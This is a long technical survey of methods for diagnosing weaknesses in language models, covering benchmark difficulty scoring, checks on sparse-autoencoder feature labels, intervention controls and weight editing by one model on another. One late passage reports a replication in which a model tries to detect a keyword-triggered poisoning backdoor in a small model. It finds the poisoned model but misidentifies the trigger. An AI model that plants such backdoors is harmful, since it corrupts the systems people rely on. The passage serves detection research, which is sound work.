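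Using people's success rates to measure difficulty avoids this problem. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) does this for problems from mathematics competitions, but uses the success rates of language models for GSM8K. The drawback of human scores is that different things are hard for people and for models. An eight-digit date isn't very hard for a person, but a model that splits it into awkward tokens may fail on it. Adjusting for human difficulty would leave that failure visible, which is useful if the hypothesis is about dates but adds a confound if it is about something else. It seems sensible to run the regression with both kinds of score and to distrust a feature whose coefficient vanishes under either.

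Educational testers use a more refined method. They check for differential item functioning, which means that a question is harder for one group than for another of equal ability. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) applies this method to translated benchmarks. It takes the quarter of the questions whose difficulty rank varies least between languages and uses them as anchors to put the languages on a common scale. It then tests each remaining question for a shift in difficulty, with a correction that aims to keep false alarms to about 5% of the questions flagged.

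A tester could check for a weakness in temporal reasoning by using questions without dates or durations as anchors to estimate the model's general ability, then seeing whether the model does worse on questions about time than that ability predicts. A single model gives only one right or wrong answer per question, or a few if the tester repeats the question, so the tester would have to analyze the questions about time as a group.

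*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) includes such differences in its formula. It represents models and questions as points in a space. For a given overall performance of the model and easiness of the question, the model is more likely to answer correctly if the two points are close. A weakness with time might appear as a cluster of questions about time that lie far from one model and near others. The Rasch model can't represent this, because it gives a more able model a better chance on every question.

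The need for a difficulty score disappears if the tester can ask the same question in two forms. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) asks multiple-choice questions in several languages and assumes that translation doesn't change how hard the underlying problem is. If a model has ability θ₁ in one language and θ₂ in another, the difference in its log-odds on question i is

(θ₁ − b_i) − (θ₂ − b_i) = θ₁ − θ₂,

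and the difficulty b_i cancels. The pairs of dates in eight digits and in words work in the same way, and so did the logic question with and without names. The assumption deserves a check each time. A version of a question that is longer, or has an extra step, is a different problem, and the difference between the two versions then includes the difficulty that the design was supposed to cancel.

### Comparing two models on the same text

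Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BehaviorBox*, also use an SAE to find weak spots, but they look for kinds of text on which one model does better than another. For each of about 80 million words, they use a separate model, Longformer, to produce 768 numbers that describe the word in its context. They append the probabilities that the two compared models gave to the word, and increase the weight of these two numbers so that they have enough influence on the SAE. An SAE with 3,000 features then groups the words. They keep a feature only if, among the words that activate it most strongly, the median difference between the two probabilities is above 0.1, or one model's probability is typically more than 2.7 times the other's.

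A language model names the surviving groups, and the researchers correct or discard bad names by hand. When they compared versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2 with 7 and 13 billion weights, the larger versions were better at predicting archaic spellings and vernacular. Llama was better than OLMo at predicting tabs and quotation marks.

The researchers then tested some of these findings on new text. They let the 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama and OLMo write freely, sampled 500 texts from each, and checked whether eight strings were more frequent in the output of the model that had predicted them better. Six of the eight differences were significant at the 5% level. The prediction failed for a piece of HTML code, and the string "morrow" didn't occur in either sample. This test gives firmer support than agreement with known weaknesses, because its results could have contradicted the findings.

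Comparing two models on the same word removes much of the confounding from word difficulty, since a rare word is hard for both. But the features come from Longformer's representation of the text, so they aren't evidence about the activations of either model. The comparison also misses weaknesses the models share. If both are equally bad at predicting the word that completes a statement about which event came first, they will give that word similar probabilities, and the filter will discard the feature for such statements.

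## Checking that a feature means what its label says

Competency Gaps uses the labels of a few features, such as "Cooking time durations in recipe instructions", to connect Llama's low scores to the topic of time. If a label is wrong, the low score applies to some other topic. A tester can check a label by running new texts through the model and recording where the feature is active, which doesn't require looking at the model's mistakes.

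### How a label comes about

Having a language model write a feature's label from the passages that activate it most strongly goes back to a 2023 OpenAI project, which labeled neurons, the individual units inside a layer. A second language model often then uses the label to predict activity on other texts, and the accuracy of its predictions is the label's interpretability score.

A feature's top passages show only where it is active, so they can fit several labels. "Simmer for twenty minutes", "bake for an hour" and "chill overnight" fit "cooking times", "durations" and "recipes" equally well. In early experiments for *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) asked a language model to write new texts like a feature's top passages. The new texts were less likely to activate the feature when the prompt also included its automatic label. From reading samples,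 they attributed this to labels that were too general and imprecise.

A label based on a unit's strongest activations can also miss inputs, because those activations are a small and unusual part of what the unit does. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic whose weaker activations include stories of other voyages and steam engines of the period. Some of its activations seemed unrelated until he noticed that the next word was often "boat". The labelling tool had used only the words before the activation.

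### Two kinds of error

Sensitivity is the share of texts fitting the label on which the feature is active. Precision is the share of texts activating the feature that fit the label. Suppose a tester checks a feature labelled "durations" on 10,000 sentences, of which 200 mention a duration:

| | Feature active | Feature silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a duration | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Doesn't mention a duration | 180 | 9,620 | 9,800 |
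| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The sensitivity is 120 / 200 = 60%, so the feature misses two durations in five. The precision is 120 / 300 = 40%, so most of the sentences that activate the feature are not about durations.

A common way of testing labels would hide the low precision. If the tester takes 100 sentences with durations and 100 random sentences without, the feature will be active on about 60 of the sentences with durations and 2 of those without. The precision then appears to be 60 / 62, or 97%. It is higher because sentences without durations, where the false positives occur, make up only half of this test but 98% of ordinary text.

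Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, were among the first to test for both errors. They took each label to mean that the neuron is active on all texts about a concept and on no others. By this standard, GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, had high error rates, even among the labels with the highest confidence scores.

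### Hard-negative texts

Random sentences make an easy test because few of them resemble a duration. A hard-negative text resembles the target concept on the surface but doesn't express it. If most of the 180 false activations came from other measurements, such as "the tank holds twenty litres", a tester could write 100 sentences of that kind. A feature that is active on 70 of them probably represents quantities.

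Hard negatives are most useful when they separate one candidate label from another. The table shows what each of four labels predicts for the same six sentences.

| Sentence | "Time" | "Digits" | "Date format" | "Recipes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simmer for 20 minutes. | active | active | silent | active |
| The siege lasted two winters. | active | silent | silent | silent |
| The van holds 20 crates. | silent | active | silent | silent |
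| The contract was signed on 14/03/2018. | active | active | active | silent |
| The spare part is number 14/03/2018. | silent | active | active | silent |
| Fold the butter into the flour. | silent | silent | silent | active |

A tester can use the sentences about the siege and the van to tell "time", "digits" and "recipes" apart, but not the recipe sentence with the 20 minutes, which is the kind of text a top-activation list would contain. In practice, the tester needs dozens of sentences of each kind and has to decide beforehand how strong an activation must be to count.

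Checking a label such as "order of events" requires even harder negative examples. "The prisoner ate before the trial" uses "before" to put two events in order, while "The prisoner stood before the judge" uses it to describe where the prisoner stood. A feature that is active on both sentences may respond only to the word "before".

Testers can find some of these sentences automatically. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) search for sentences that are similar to the ones that activate the feature but don't activate it. They developed this method because existing labels tended to be too broad and didn't account for features with more than one meaning.

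### Features that miss part of their own concept

When a feature does not activate on a text that fits its label, either the label is too broad or the feature activates on only some of the texts it should. To tell these apart, Tian and colleagues measure sensitivity without using a label. They collect 15 short passages that activate a feature, show them to GPT-4.1-mini, and ask it for ten new texts of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

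Tian and colleagues tried this on an SAE with about a million features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 50% or less, and 23 of these were at 20% or less. They conclude that "many" interpretable features have poor sensitivity, although 82 is only 6% of the group. Some of the 82 probably scored that low by chance, since each feature was tested on only ten texts, and a feature with a true sensitivity of 70% has a 15% chance of scoring 50% or less. However, they had already excluded about four-fifths of the features they sampled, because these activated too rarely or often did not activate on shortened versions of their own passages. The share among all features could therefore be quite different.

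A feature might fail to activate because GPT-4.1-mini's text didn't express the intended concept. To check this, the researchers gave human annotators 62 of the texts that had failed to activate a feature, mixed with genuine activating passages and texts written for other features. Without knowing which was which, the annotators rated 79% of the failed texts as indistinguishable from the feature's own passages, compared with 83% of the genuine passages.

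One known cause is feature absorption. Training penalises an SAE for using many features at once, so when a specific feature and a general one both fit a text, the SAE may learn to use only the specific one. A feature for mathematics may then fail to activate on algebra because a feature for algebra activates instead. In a related effect, feature splitting, a larger dictionary divides one broad feature into several narrow ones. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew in all seven types of SAE they compared, so using a larger SAE does not solve the problem.

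Absorption can make a model appear to have a weakness it doesn't have. Suppose that 60 of the 80 durations missed in the worked count are cooking times, and that the SAE has a separate feature for cooking times that is active on all 60. A tester who looks only at the "durations" feature might conclude that the model represents cooking times badly. Counting a duration as detected when either feature is active raises the sensitivity from 60% to 180 / 200 = 90%. Before treating an inactive feature as a sign of weakness, a tester should check whether a more specific feature is active on the same texts.

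### Scoring competing labels

InterpAgent, the system that writes 12 prompts that should activate a feature and 12 matched controls, ranks its candidate labels by seven measures:

| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Detection F1 | How well a language model can use the label to pick out texts that activate the feature |
| Fuzzing F1 | How well it can do the same for highlighted words within a text |
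| Surprisal AUROC | Whether knowing the label makes activating texts easier to predict than other texts |
| Embedding similarity | How close the label and the activating texts are when software turns both into vectors |
| Coherence | A language model's judgement of how well the label fits |
| t-test | How easily chance could produce the difference in activation between the two sets of prompts |
| Cohen's d | The size of that difference, divided by the typical spread within the sets |

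F1 combines precision P and sensitivity S as 2PS / (P + S). For the "durations" feature, it is 0.48 on the 10,000 sentences and 0.74 on the balanced test, so an F1 score means little unless the reader knows which negatives were used to calculate it.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando average each label's rank over the seven measures. For the feature that turned out to respond to informal French, the best revised label had an average rank of 1.92 and the original 4.07. For another feature, no label was clearly best, with "Coding snippets and equations" averaging 2.29 and "Terms related to medical research and methodologies" 2.57. When labels with different meanings rank this closely, the system reports that the feature has several meanings and lists them all, which is more useful to a tester than a single label that leaves out the other meanings.

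The ranks have limits as evidence. They compare labels with each other, so the best of five poor labels still comes first. The t-test and Cohen's d use the same activations and partly count the same evidence twice. Twelve controls are also few. If a feature is wrongly active on 10% of texts like the controls, there is a 28% chance that all twelve will leave it silent. And the agent writes the controls itself, so it can only rule out confusions that it has thought of. (Whether agents read the results of such tests correctly is a separate problem.)

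### The dispute over "reasoning features"

Researchers disagree about whether features for reasoning have been found at all, so any claim to have found one for temporal reasoning is open to dispute. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, claim to have found reasoning features. They listed words typical of reasoning and gave each feature in an SAE a "ReasonScore", which is high if the feature is selectively active on those words. They interpret the top-scoring features as reasoning features. Other researchers look for features that are more active on step-by-step solutions than on direct answers, and report that steering with them makes a model reason at greater length.

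Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, object that step-by-step solutions are full of words like "wait", "but" and "let", and that a feature for those words would pass as a feature for reasoning. They also give a mathematical reason to expect such features. In their simplified model, an activation consists of a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and a second part that varies with how the reasoning is phrased and divided into steps:

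h = a v₁ + b g

Here v₁ is the direction of the cue, and g is spread over many other directions. The code z minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty λ on the total size of its entries. If the dictionary directions are at right angles, this shrinks every entry by λ/2, or sets it to zero if it was smaller than that.

Suppose the cue has size 3 and the varying part also has size 3, spread evenly over 100 directions with 0.3 in each. With λ = 1, the cue keeps an entry of 2.5, and the other 100 entries become zero. The code records the word "wait" and loses everything else, although both parts were equally large. This holds even if the dictionary contains all the right directions. A real SAE learns its own dictionary and encoder, so the argument explains why cue features are likely but doesn't prove that an SAE finds nothing else.

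Ma and colleagues then tested the features of six open models in 22 configurations of model, layer and data. For each configuration they compared 1,000 passages of reasoning, either solutions to hard mathematics problems or worked answers to general questions, with 1,000 passages of ordinary web text, all 64 tokens long. They took the 100 features with the largest Cohen's d between the two sets and tried to disprove the "reasoning" label in two steps.

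One step was to insert a few of the words that most strongly activate a feature into the web text, for example three single words or one three-word phrase. Depending on the configuration, between 45% and 90% of the 100 features became more active. These percentages include effects as small as a Cohen's d of 0.2 and use the strongest result from several ways of inserting the words, which makes a positive result more likely. In the 14 configurations of the main experiments, a few words still had a large effect on 23% to 66% of the features.

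In the other step they took up to 20 of the remaining features per configuration and gave each to Google's language model Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini guessed what the feature responded to and wrote texts without reasoning that should activate it. It also reworded the reasoning passages, aiming to keep their content without activating the feature. A text without reasoning counted as a success if it reached half of the feature's highest activation on the reasoning passages, and a reworded passage did if it fell below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds and could stop once it had three successes of each kind. None of the 248 features was confirmed as a reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal phrasing of textbooks, such as "We are given".

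The result is strong evidence against taking a difference in activation as proof of a reasoning feature. It is weaker evidence that such features don't exist, because the test is very strict. It takes only three counterexamples of each kind to reject a feature, and even one with a sensitivity and precision of 90% might fail against a capable model that gets ten attempts. Running the same search on features with a plain meaning, such as Spanish text, would show how often a correct label passes. The passages are also only 64 tokens long, and that much of a mathematical solution may contain little reasoning.

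This evidence applies only indirectly to ReasonScore, because Ma and colleagues chose their features by Cohen's d, which may produce a different list. One of their models was a Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, with the SAE from Galichin and colleagues' work. In that model, inserted words activated 77 of the top 100 features with the mathematics data and 59 with the general questions. Gemini examined 40 of the remaining features, and all of them failed. A score based on how active a feature is on reasoning words still seems at least as open to the objection as Cohen's d.

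Ma and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning could be spread over many features, or that one feature could mix a cue with some aspect of reasoning. So if a feature's "temporal reasoning" label fails the check, a weakness hypothesis can't use that feature as a stand-in for temporal reasoning, but the model may still be capable of it.

The same two steps are easy to apply to features about time. A tester can insert "before", "minutes" or "in 1834" into sentences that require no reasoning about time, and can reword "Ana left before Ben arrived" as "Ben came to an empty house, because Ana had gone". A feature for the order of events should not activate on the inserted words but should stay active on the reworded sentence.

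### Cammarata's essay on neurons

If labels for SAE features are fragile, it may be better to label the model's own neurons. Researchers had largely given up on this because many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things, which they explained by superposition. Cammarata, who helped establish that view and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread the evidence. He thinks most neurons have one main meaning and some related ones, and that better tools can find that main meaning.

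His essay gives preliminary figures for Qwen3-32B, an open model. About 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a similar exercise on GPT-2 XL. Using modern AI tools, Cammarata found one main meaning for about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons. In 2023, his project at OpenAI had counted only 1.7% of the model's neurons as interpretable.

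The 1.7% and 90% figures are hard to compare because, as thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*, they involve different models and different standards. Cammarata writes that his figure depends on how far into a neuron's weak activations one looks and what one counts as "one thing", and he calls the essay a working hypothesis.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Several of its examples still look to him like neurons with multiple meanings. Hindustan Times reports a further worry that people can understand some of what a neuron does without knowing whether they have understood all of it. Both concerns are about how well labels predict a neuron's activity. A loose label may cover many texts that don't activate the neuron, and an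 incomplete one misses texts that do.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-wrote, is a later technical companion to the essay. It evaluates neuron descriptions through detection, simulated activations and synthesised inputs, and compares neurons with random directions. These tests are better than asking whether a description sounds coherent, because a coherent description can still fail them. The paper concludes that neurons are "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable".

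Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examine what neurons add to a model's output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts on different prompts. One of their examples also shows that a label based on inputs can miss a neuron's effect on the output. A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct pushes the output towards "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about who wrote one of the Gospels. The neuron's automatic label leaves out the name.

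### When a wider label is a discovery

Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in an old image model that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He now describes it as a detector of V shapes, which both contain. He may have discovered what the neuron detects, or he may have chosen a label broad enough to cover two unrelated things, since almost any two objects share some property.

The two labels predict different responses to new images. If the neuron detects V shapes, it should respond to a V that is neither a cat nor a car, but not to a round-faced animal. It reportedly responds to V-shaped flames, foxes' faces and the corner of a pool table, but not to a snail's shell, which fits the V-shape label. These images are stronger evidence if Cammarata had already settled on the V shape when he looked at them, because images that helped him think of it can't also confirm it.

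Another of his neurons mostly responded to "pr", but also to Bengali text and to strings in Base64, a code that turns data into letters and digits. When he decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, both contained words with "pr". Base64 turns "pro" into cHJv, but turns "pro" with a space in front into IHBybw. If the wider label, "pr in any writing", is right, the neuron should respond to both versions, whereas a neuron that had learned only the string cHJ would not respond to the second.

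A third example is less convincing as a single meaning. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this growth "recursive generalization", and it plausibly explains how the neuron came to respond to all three. But a tester can't use this history to predict which phrase the neuron would respond to next. The label "phrases related to something that contains iy" would cover a vast number of texts, and the neuron presumably doesn't respond to most of them, so an accurate label would list the separate cases.

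A feature that is active on cooking times and historical dates could also be given either a broad label, "time", or a narrow one, "cooking times or historical dates". A tester should fix both labels and then collect 50 new sentences that fit only the broad one, such as "The film runs for two hours" or "The lease ends on Tuesday". If the feature is active on 45 of them, the broad label has correctly predicted activity that the narrow one didn't. If it is active on only 4, the label "time" is too broad.

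The tester also needs hard negatives such as "The tank holds two hundred litres", because a feature for quantities would also respond to the sentence about the film. If the feature is active on 25 of the 50 sentences, both labels are wrong and the tester needs a third label.

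## Intervening on the model to test a proposed cause

A feature can have an accurate label and be active on most of a model's wrong answers without contributing to any of the errors, so a tester also has to intervene on it. Researchers mostly developed interventions to explain things that models do well, such as recalling a capital city. To explain a failure, the tester must also decide at the start whether the proposed cause is something present in the activations or something missing from them.

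### Removing a feature, adding it and restoring what is missing

Several language models have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. One explanation is that they read the numbers as dates, since 11 September comes after 8 September. If so, an active "dates" feature is causing the error, and removing that feature should correct it. A correction would show that the feature was necessary for the error on those questions.

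The tester can also add the feature on questions the model gets right, such as whether 6.15 is larger than 6.4. If the model now answers that 6.15 is larger, adding the feature is sufficient to cause the error in this setting. The new mistakes have to be of the same kind as the old ones, because a model that outputs random characters also gets the question wrong, but for reasons unrelated to dates.

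A real cause can fail either test. Suppose "dates" causes errors only when the question doesn't contain the word "decimal". Adding the feature to questions with that word would produce no errors, even though it contributes to errors on other questions. Or suppose "dates" and "Bible verses" can each produce the error alone (verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8). Removing "dates" would leave the answer wrong, and the tester would have to remove both features to correct it.

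Under other hypotheses, the model fails because something is missing. For example, its activations may not represent which of two dates comes first. The tester has nothing to remove in these cases, so they patch in activations from a run that succeeded, such as a run on the same question with the dates written in words instead of eight digits.

### How much of the gap a patch restores

Let m be the model's raw score for the right answer minus its raw score for the wrong one, so that a positive m means the model answers correctly. The restored share is the part of the gap between the two runs that the patch closes:

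restored share = (m_patched − m_failing) / (m_successful − m_failing)

Suppose a model is asked whether the clinic (14032018) or the school (02112019) opened first, and m is −1.2 with eight-digit dates and 2.8 with dates in words. The tester copies the activations at the last token of each date from the run with dates in words into the eight-digit run, and m rises to 1.8. The restored share is (1.8 + 1.2) / (2.8 + 1.2) = 75%.

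The answer changes once the share passes 30%, because m then becomes positive. A patch that restores 25% has a real effect but leaves the answer wrong, so it makes sense to report both the share and the number of corrected answers. Averaging the shares of many questions can be misleading, because if the two runs differ by only 0.1 on one question, a change of 0.3 counts as 300%. It is safer to add up the changes over all questions and divide by the sum of the gaps.

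A high share means little if the patch comes late in the network. At the last layer and last token, the activation determines the answer, so copying it always restores 100%. Patching the date tokens at an early layer is more informative. To help interpret the result, the tester can also copy activations from a second source run, using a question in which the school opened first. If the patch supplies the dates, the model should answer "the school". If it still answers "the clinic", the patch probably helped in some more general way.

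### Controls

Almost any disturbance will correct some errors, especially on questions with two possible answers. The invented results below cover 100 decimal comparisons that a model gets wrong and 100 that it gets right.

| Change to the activations | Errors corrected | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove "dates" | 46 | 4 |
| Remove an unrelated feature of equal strength | 11 | 9 |
| Add a random direction of equal length | 5 | 4 |
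| Add a random direction ten times as long | 48 | 51 |

The long random direction corrects the most errors, but only because it reduces the model to guessing. Removing "dates" gives a net gain of 42 correct answers, compared with 2 for removing the unrelated feature.

A random direction of equal norm (length) checks whether the size of the disturbance alone explains the effect. It is a weak control because in a space of 4,096 dimensions, such as the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so a random direction barely overlaps with anything that the later layers use. An unrelated feature is a stronger control if it is active on the same questions as the suspected feature, about as often and as strongly. Either control should get as many attempts as the suspected feature. Trying twenty strengths for "dates" and one for the control would favour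 "dates", and so would picking "dates" as the best of thousands of features.

*Writing Weights or Training Them?* (2026) shows why a random control doesn't replace a comparison with the unmodified model. The researchers had GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, edit the weights of a small language model to improve its spatial reasoning. The small model got 34 of 128 questions about frames of reference right before the edit, 31 after it, and 26 after a random change of matched size. Comparing the edit only with the random change would make a drop in score look like a small gain.

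The tester should also run the intervention on unrelated tasks and look for general damage, such as unreadable answers or endless repetition. If removing "dates" corrects decimal comparisons but leaves the model unable to answer which month follows March, the result may still support the hypothesis about decimals, but the intervention wouldn't be a usable repair. If the model also gets worse at spelling and translation, the intervention has probably disturbed much more than dates.

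### Monitor and the comparison of 9.11 with 9.8

The dates explanation comes from Monitor, an interface released in 2024 by Transluce, a non-profit research lab. Monitor shows which neurons were active when Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave an answer. Transluce had used language models to write descriptions of all 458,752 neurons in the model's MLPs (multilayer perceptrons, the part of each layer that processes every token separately). On a sample of neurons that people had also described, the language models' descriptions scored 0.61 on an automatic quality measure and the human ones scored 0.55.

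Monitor groups the active neurons by their descriptions. The user can suppress a group and run the question again. When the model answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.8, the groups included neurons for dates and Bible verses, and suppressing those neurons corrected the answer.

A user commenting on *introducing transluce a letter from the founders* reported a similar repair. Llama had answered that there were zero r's in "berry". The user found that neurons for currency and Indian cities were active, presumably because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. After the user suppressed those neurons, Llama correctly answered two.

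A corrected answer to one question is weak evidence for either explanation, though both are plausible. It shows that the suppressed neurons influenced that answer. A user who keeps suppressing groups of neurons until the answer is right will sometimes succeed by luck. A neuron described as responding to Bible verses may respond to any pair of numbers with a separator between them.

A stronger test of the dates explanation would use many comparisons of three kinds. For 9.11 and 9.8, date order and decimal order differ, so suppressing the neurons should correct errors. For 9.12 and 9.11, the two orders agree, so suppression shouldn't help and might hurt. The pair 9.87 and 9.9 can't be dates, because no month has 87 days, and few chapters have 87 verses. If the model is as likely to call 9.87 larger than 9.9 as to call 9.11 larger than 9.8, it may be comparing the digits after the point as whole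 numbers, and dates and verses may have little effect on its answers.

### The small model that did not finish its answers

On 2 November 2026, Takehi, Teoh, Zhang and Khattab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, in which one language model repairs another by editing its weights. They gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model from Alibaba. Astra could analyse and change the weights in Python and test its edits on practice problems in up to 50 batches, but it couldn't train the model. The final edit changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

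Qwen's answers pointed to repetition, rather than weak mathematics, as the reason for its score of 7.9%. According to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, 85 of the first 96 answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens because the model kept repeating itself. On the full test, 93% of answers reached the limit. Astra traced the repetition to one direction that the MLPs in layers 15 and 19 write into the activations, and changed the weights that write it. The share of answers reaching the limit fell to 33.1%.

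As a control, the researchers let Astra edit Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely repeats itself. Its MATH-500 score, 6.8% before the edits, never rose above 7.7%. According to the news report *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* (2026), this was because ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra didn't come from one local fault that an edit could remove.

Later work further supports the corrected diagnosis. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, turned off Qwen's thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers, and the unedited model got 41.0% of MATH-500 right. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 5.5 in place of Astra and found that every answer the unedited model finished was correct. Those answers were probably to the easier problems, since an edited model that finished far more answers got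 85% of them right. Still, the edit repaired a failure to finish when thinking mode was on, and the model could already do most of the mathematics.

Sato (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Changes How an LLM Uses Python for Computational Biology*, found a similar pattern on another task. Sato compared Qwen with a version edited by Claude Opus 5.5 as both used Python to solve biology problems. In 64 comparisons, only the edited model gave a technically correct final answer. In 36 of these, the original model had computed the correct value but hadn't submitted it properly. In 13 of the 64, the edit corrected the computation itself, so it did more than help the model submit values it could already compute.

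### Did the edit find the cause?

A working edit doesn't prove that the direction in layers 15 and 19 causes the repetition. Syed compared the published weights with the originals and found that the change has a simple form. On the affected columns of the weight matrix W, with u as the direction at length 1, it is

W′ = W − 6uuᵀW.

Subtracting uuᵀW once would remove everything that these weights write along u. Subtracting it six times multiplies that part by −5, which reverses and amplifies it. The edit is therefore closer to steering the model away from repetition than to removing a cause. The direction is somewhat connected to the failure, because the affected neurons write 40–56% more along it when the model is repeating itself than when it finishes.

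Other, different changes also reduce the repetition. Claude made the model less likely to write "Wait", which began most of the repeated passages, and more likely to write the marker that ends its thinking. It also scaled down the model's raw scores for all tokens, which has the same effect as raising the temperature (how randomly the model picks its next token). Syed trained 1,398 weights, most of them in the first three layers, on the model's own correct answers. In *Self-WSP* (2026), where Qwen edits its own weights, one version of the model differs from the original in only 16 numbers, which control how quickly the influence of earlier text fades in the first layer.

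| Change | MATH-500 before | MATH-500 after |
|---|---|---|
| Astra's edit to layers 15 and 19 | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude's edit to the output (Kundu) | 6.7% | 58.1% |
| Only the temperature part of Claude's edit (Kundu) | 6.7% | 20.9% |
| 1,398 trained weights, limit of 4,096 tokens (Syed) | 15.4% | 42.9% |
| 16 numbers in the first layer (*Self-WSP*) | 7.0% | 24.2% |

The token limits and marking rules differed between rows, so the table can't be used to rank the edits. It does show that the repetition can be interrupted in many places, just as a car can be stopped by braking or by cutting off the fuel. A successful repair therefore doesn't show that the fault lies where the repair was made.

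The small number of weights is also weaker evidence than it seems. When Syed trained 1,398 weights in random positions, accuracy was 16.3%. With 139,750 random positions, about as many as Astra changed, it was 43.4%. The comparison isn't exact, because Syed's weights had the benefit of training and Astra's didn't. But an edit of this size doesn't need carefully chosen positions to stop the repetition.

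Kundu added the temperature row as a control after noticing what Claude had done. Temperature accounts for about a third of the gain on MATH-500 and nearly all of the gain on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Without this control, the IFEval gain would look like evidence that the edit to "Wait" helps on other tasks. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026) instead excludes the temperature effect by preventing the editing model from changing the final parts of the network that produce the scores.

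Kundu also measured repetition directly. After Claude's edits, 29–39% of the answers still reached the token limit, but only 1–7% ended in a loop. The other answers that reached the limit contained long reasoning that was cut off before it finished. Counting every answer at the limit as repetition would therefore overstate how much of the original fault remained after the edits.

Syed refined the diagnosis by showing that the unedited model could detect when reasoning was finished but rarely reached that point by itself. When given the finished reasoning of a trained version, it assigned more than a 50% probability to ending its thinking at the same point in 94% of cases.

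A repair can also work when its explanation is wrong. In *Self-WSP*, an edit raised accuracy on GSM8K's school word problems from 11.8% to 61.0%. The model's explanation was that the edit undid a scaling by a certain number, but that number was only an average the model had just read from the weights. The cause it gave probably doesn't exist, so the higher accuracy does not confirm the explanation.

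### The Alan Turing Institute's replication

In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) describe three days spent at the Alan Turing Institute repeating other parts of the MIT work. They didn't rerun the Qwen edit, but they conclude, citing other people's critiques, that the edit's gain comes from stopping the repetition and shrinks sharply under other sampling settings. Kundu's figures fit this, since the unedited model scored 19.6% at a temperature of 1.0 and 7.8% at 0.6.

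The researchers reproduced MIT's finding that Astra can tell from a small network's weights which game it plays. Astra was right in all 12 attempts, but did no better than chance after they shuffled the weights. On three new games the researchers designed, Astra usually worked out where things were on the board but missed most of the rules. It seems to rely heavily on the network's first layer, where the weights for each square form a rough map of the game.

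Astra also had to pick out which of two small language models had been poisoned, that is, trained to write gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. It picked the right model in all 10 runs when the poisoning had gone on throughout training. However, it identified a few rare tokens as the keyword, and these were probably traces of the gibberish. Astra had found a real difference in the weights but explained it wrongly. Only a test of behaviour, such as giving the model the supposed keyword, would have revealed the mistake.

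### How a successful patch can mislead

Patching a single direction can restore an answer by a route that the model never uses, even though it looks more precise than patching a whole activation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda describe this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). It can occur even in a toy model whose activation has three numbers, h₁, h₂ and h₃. The model's output is 2h₂ + h₃, and a positive output means "Ana left first".

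- h₁ follows the order of events, but no later layer reads it.
- h₂ is zero on every ordinary input, although the output would respond to it.
- h₃ follows the order of events and determines the answer.

The failing run has the activation (−1, 0, −1) and an output of −1. The successful run has (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1. Suppose a tester patches only the direction (1, 1, 0), which means copying the average of h₁ and h₂ from the successful run and leaving everything else unchanged. That average is −0.5 in the failing run and 0.5 in the successful one, so the patch adds 1 to both h₁ and h₂. The activation becomes (0, 1, −1), and the output is 2 × 1 − 1 = 1.

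The restored share is 100%, yet the patch hasn't changed h₃, the only number that carries the order to the output. It copied information from h₁, which the model doesn't use, into h₂, which is normally inactive. Makelov, Lange and Nanda found directions like this in a real language model too.

To detect the illusion, a tester can split the direction into a part that later layers read and a part that they don't. If the direction were part of the mechanism, copying only the first part would restore the answer. In the toy model, that part is h₂, and copying it changes nothing because it is zero in both runs.

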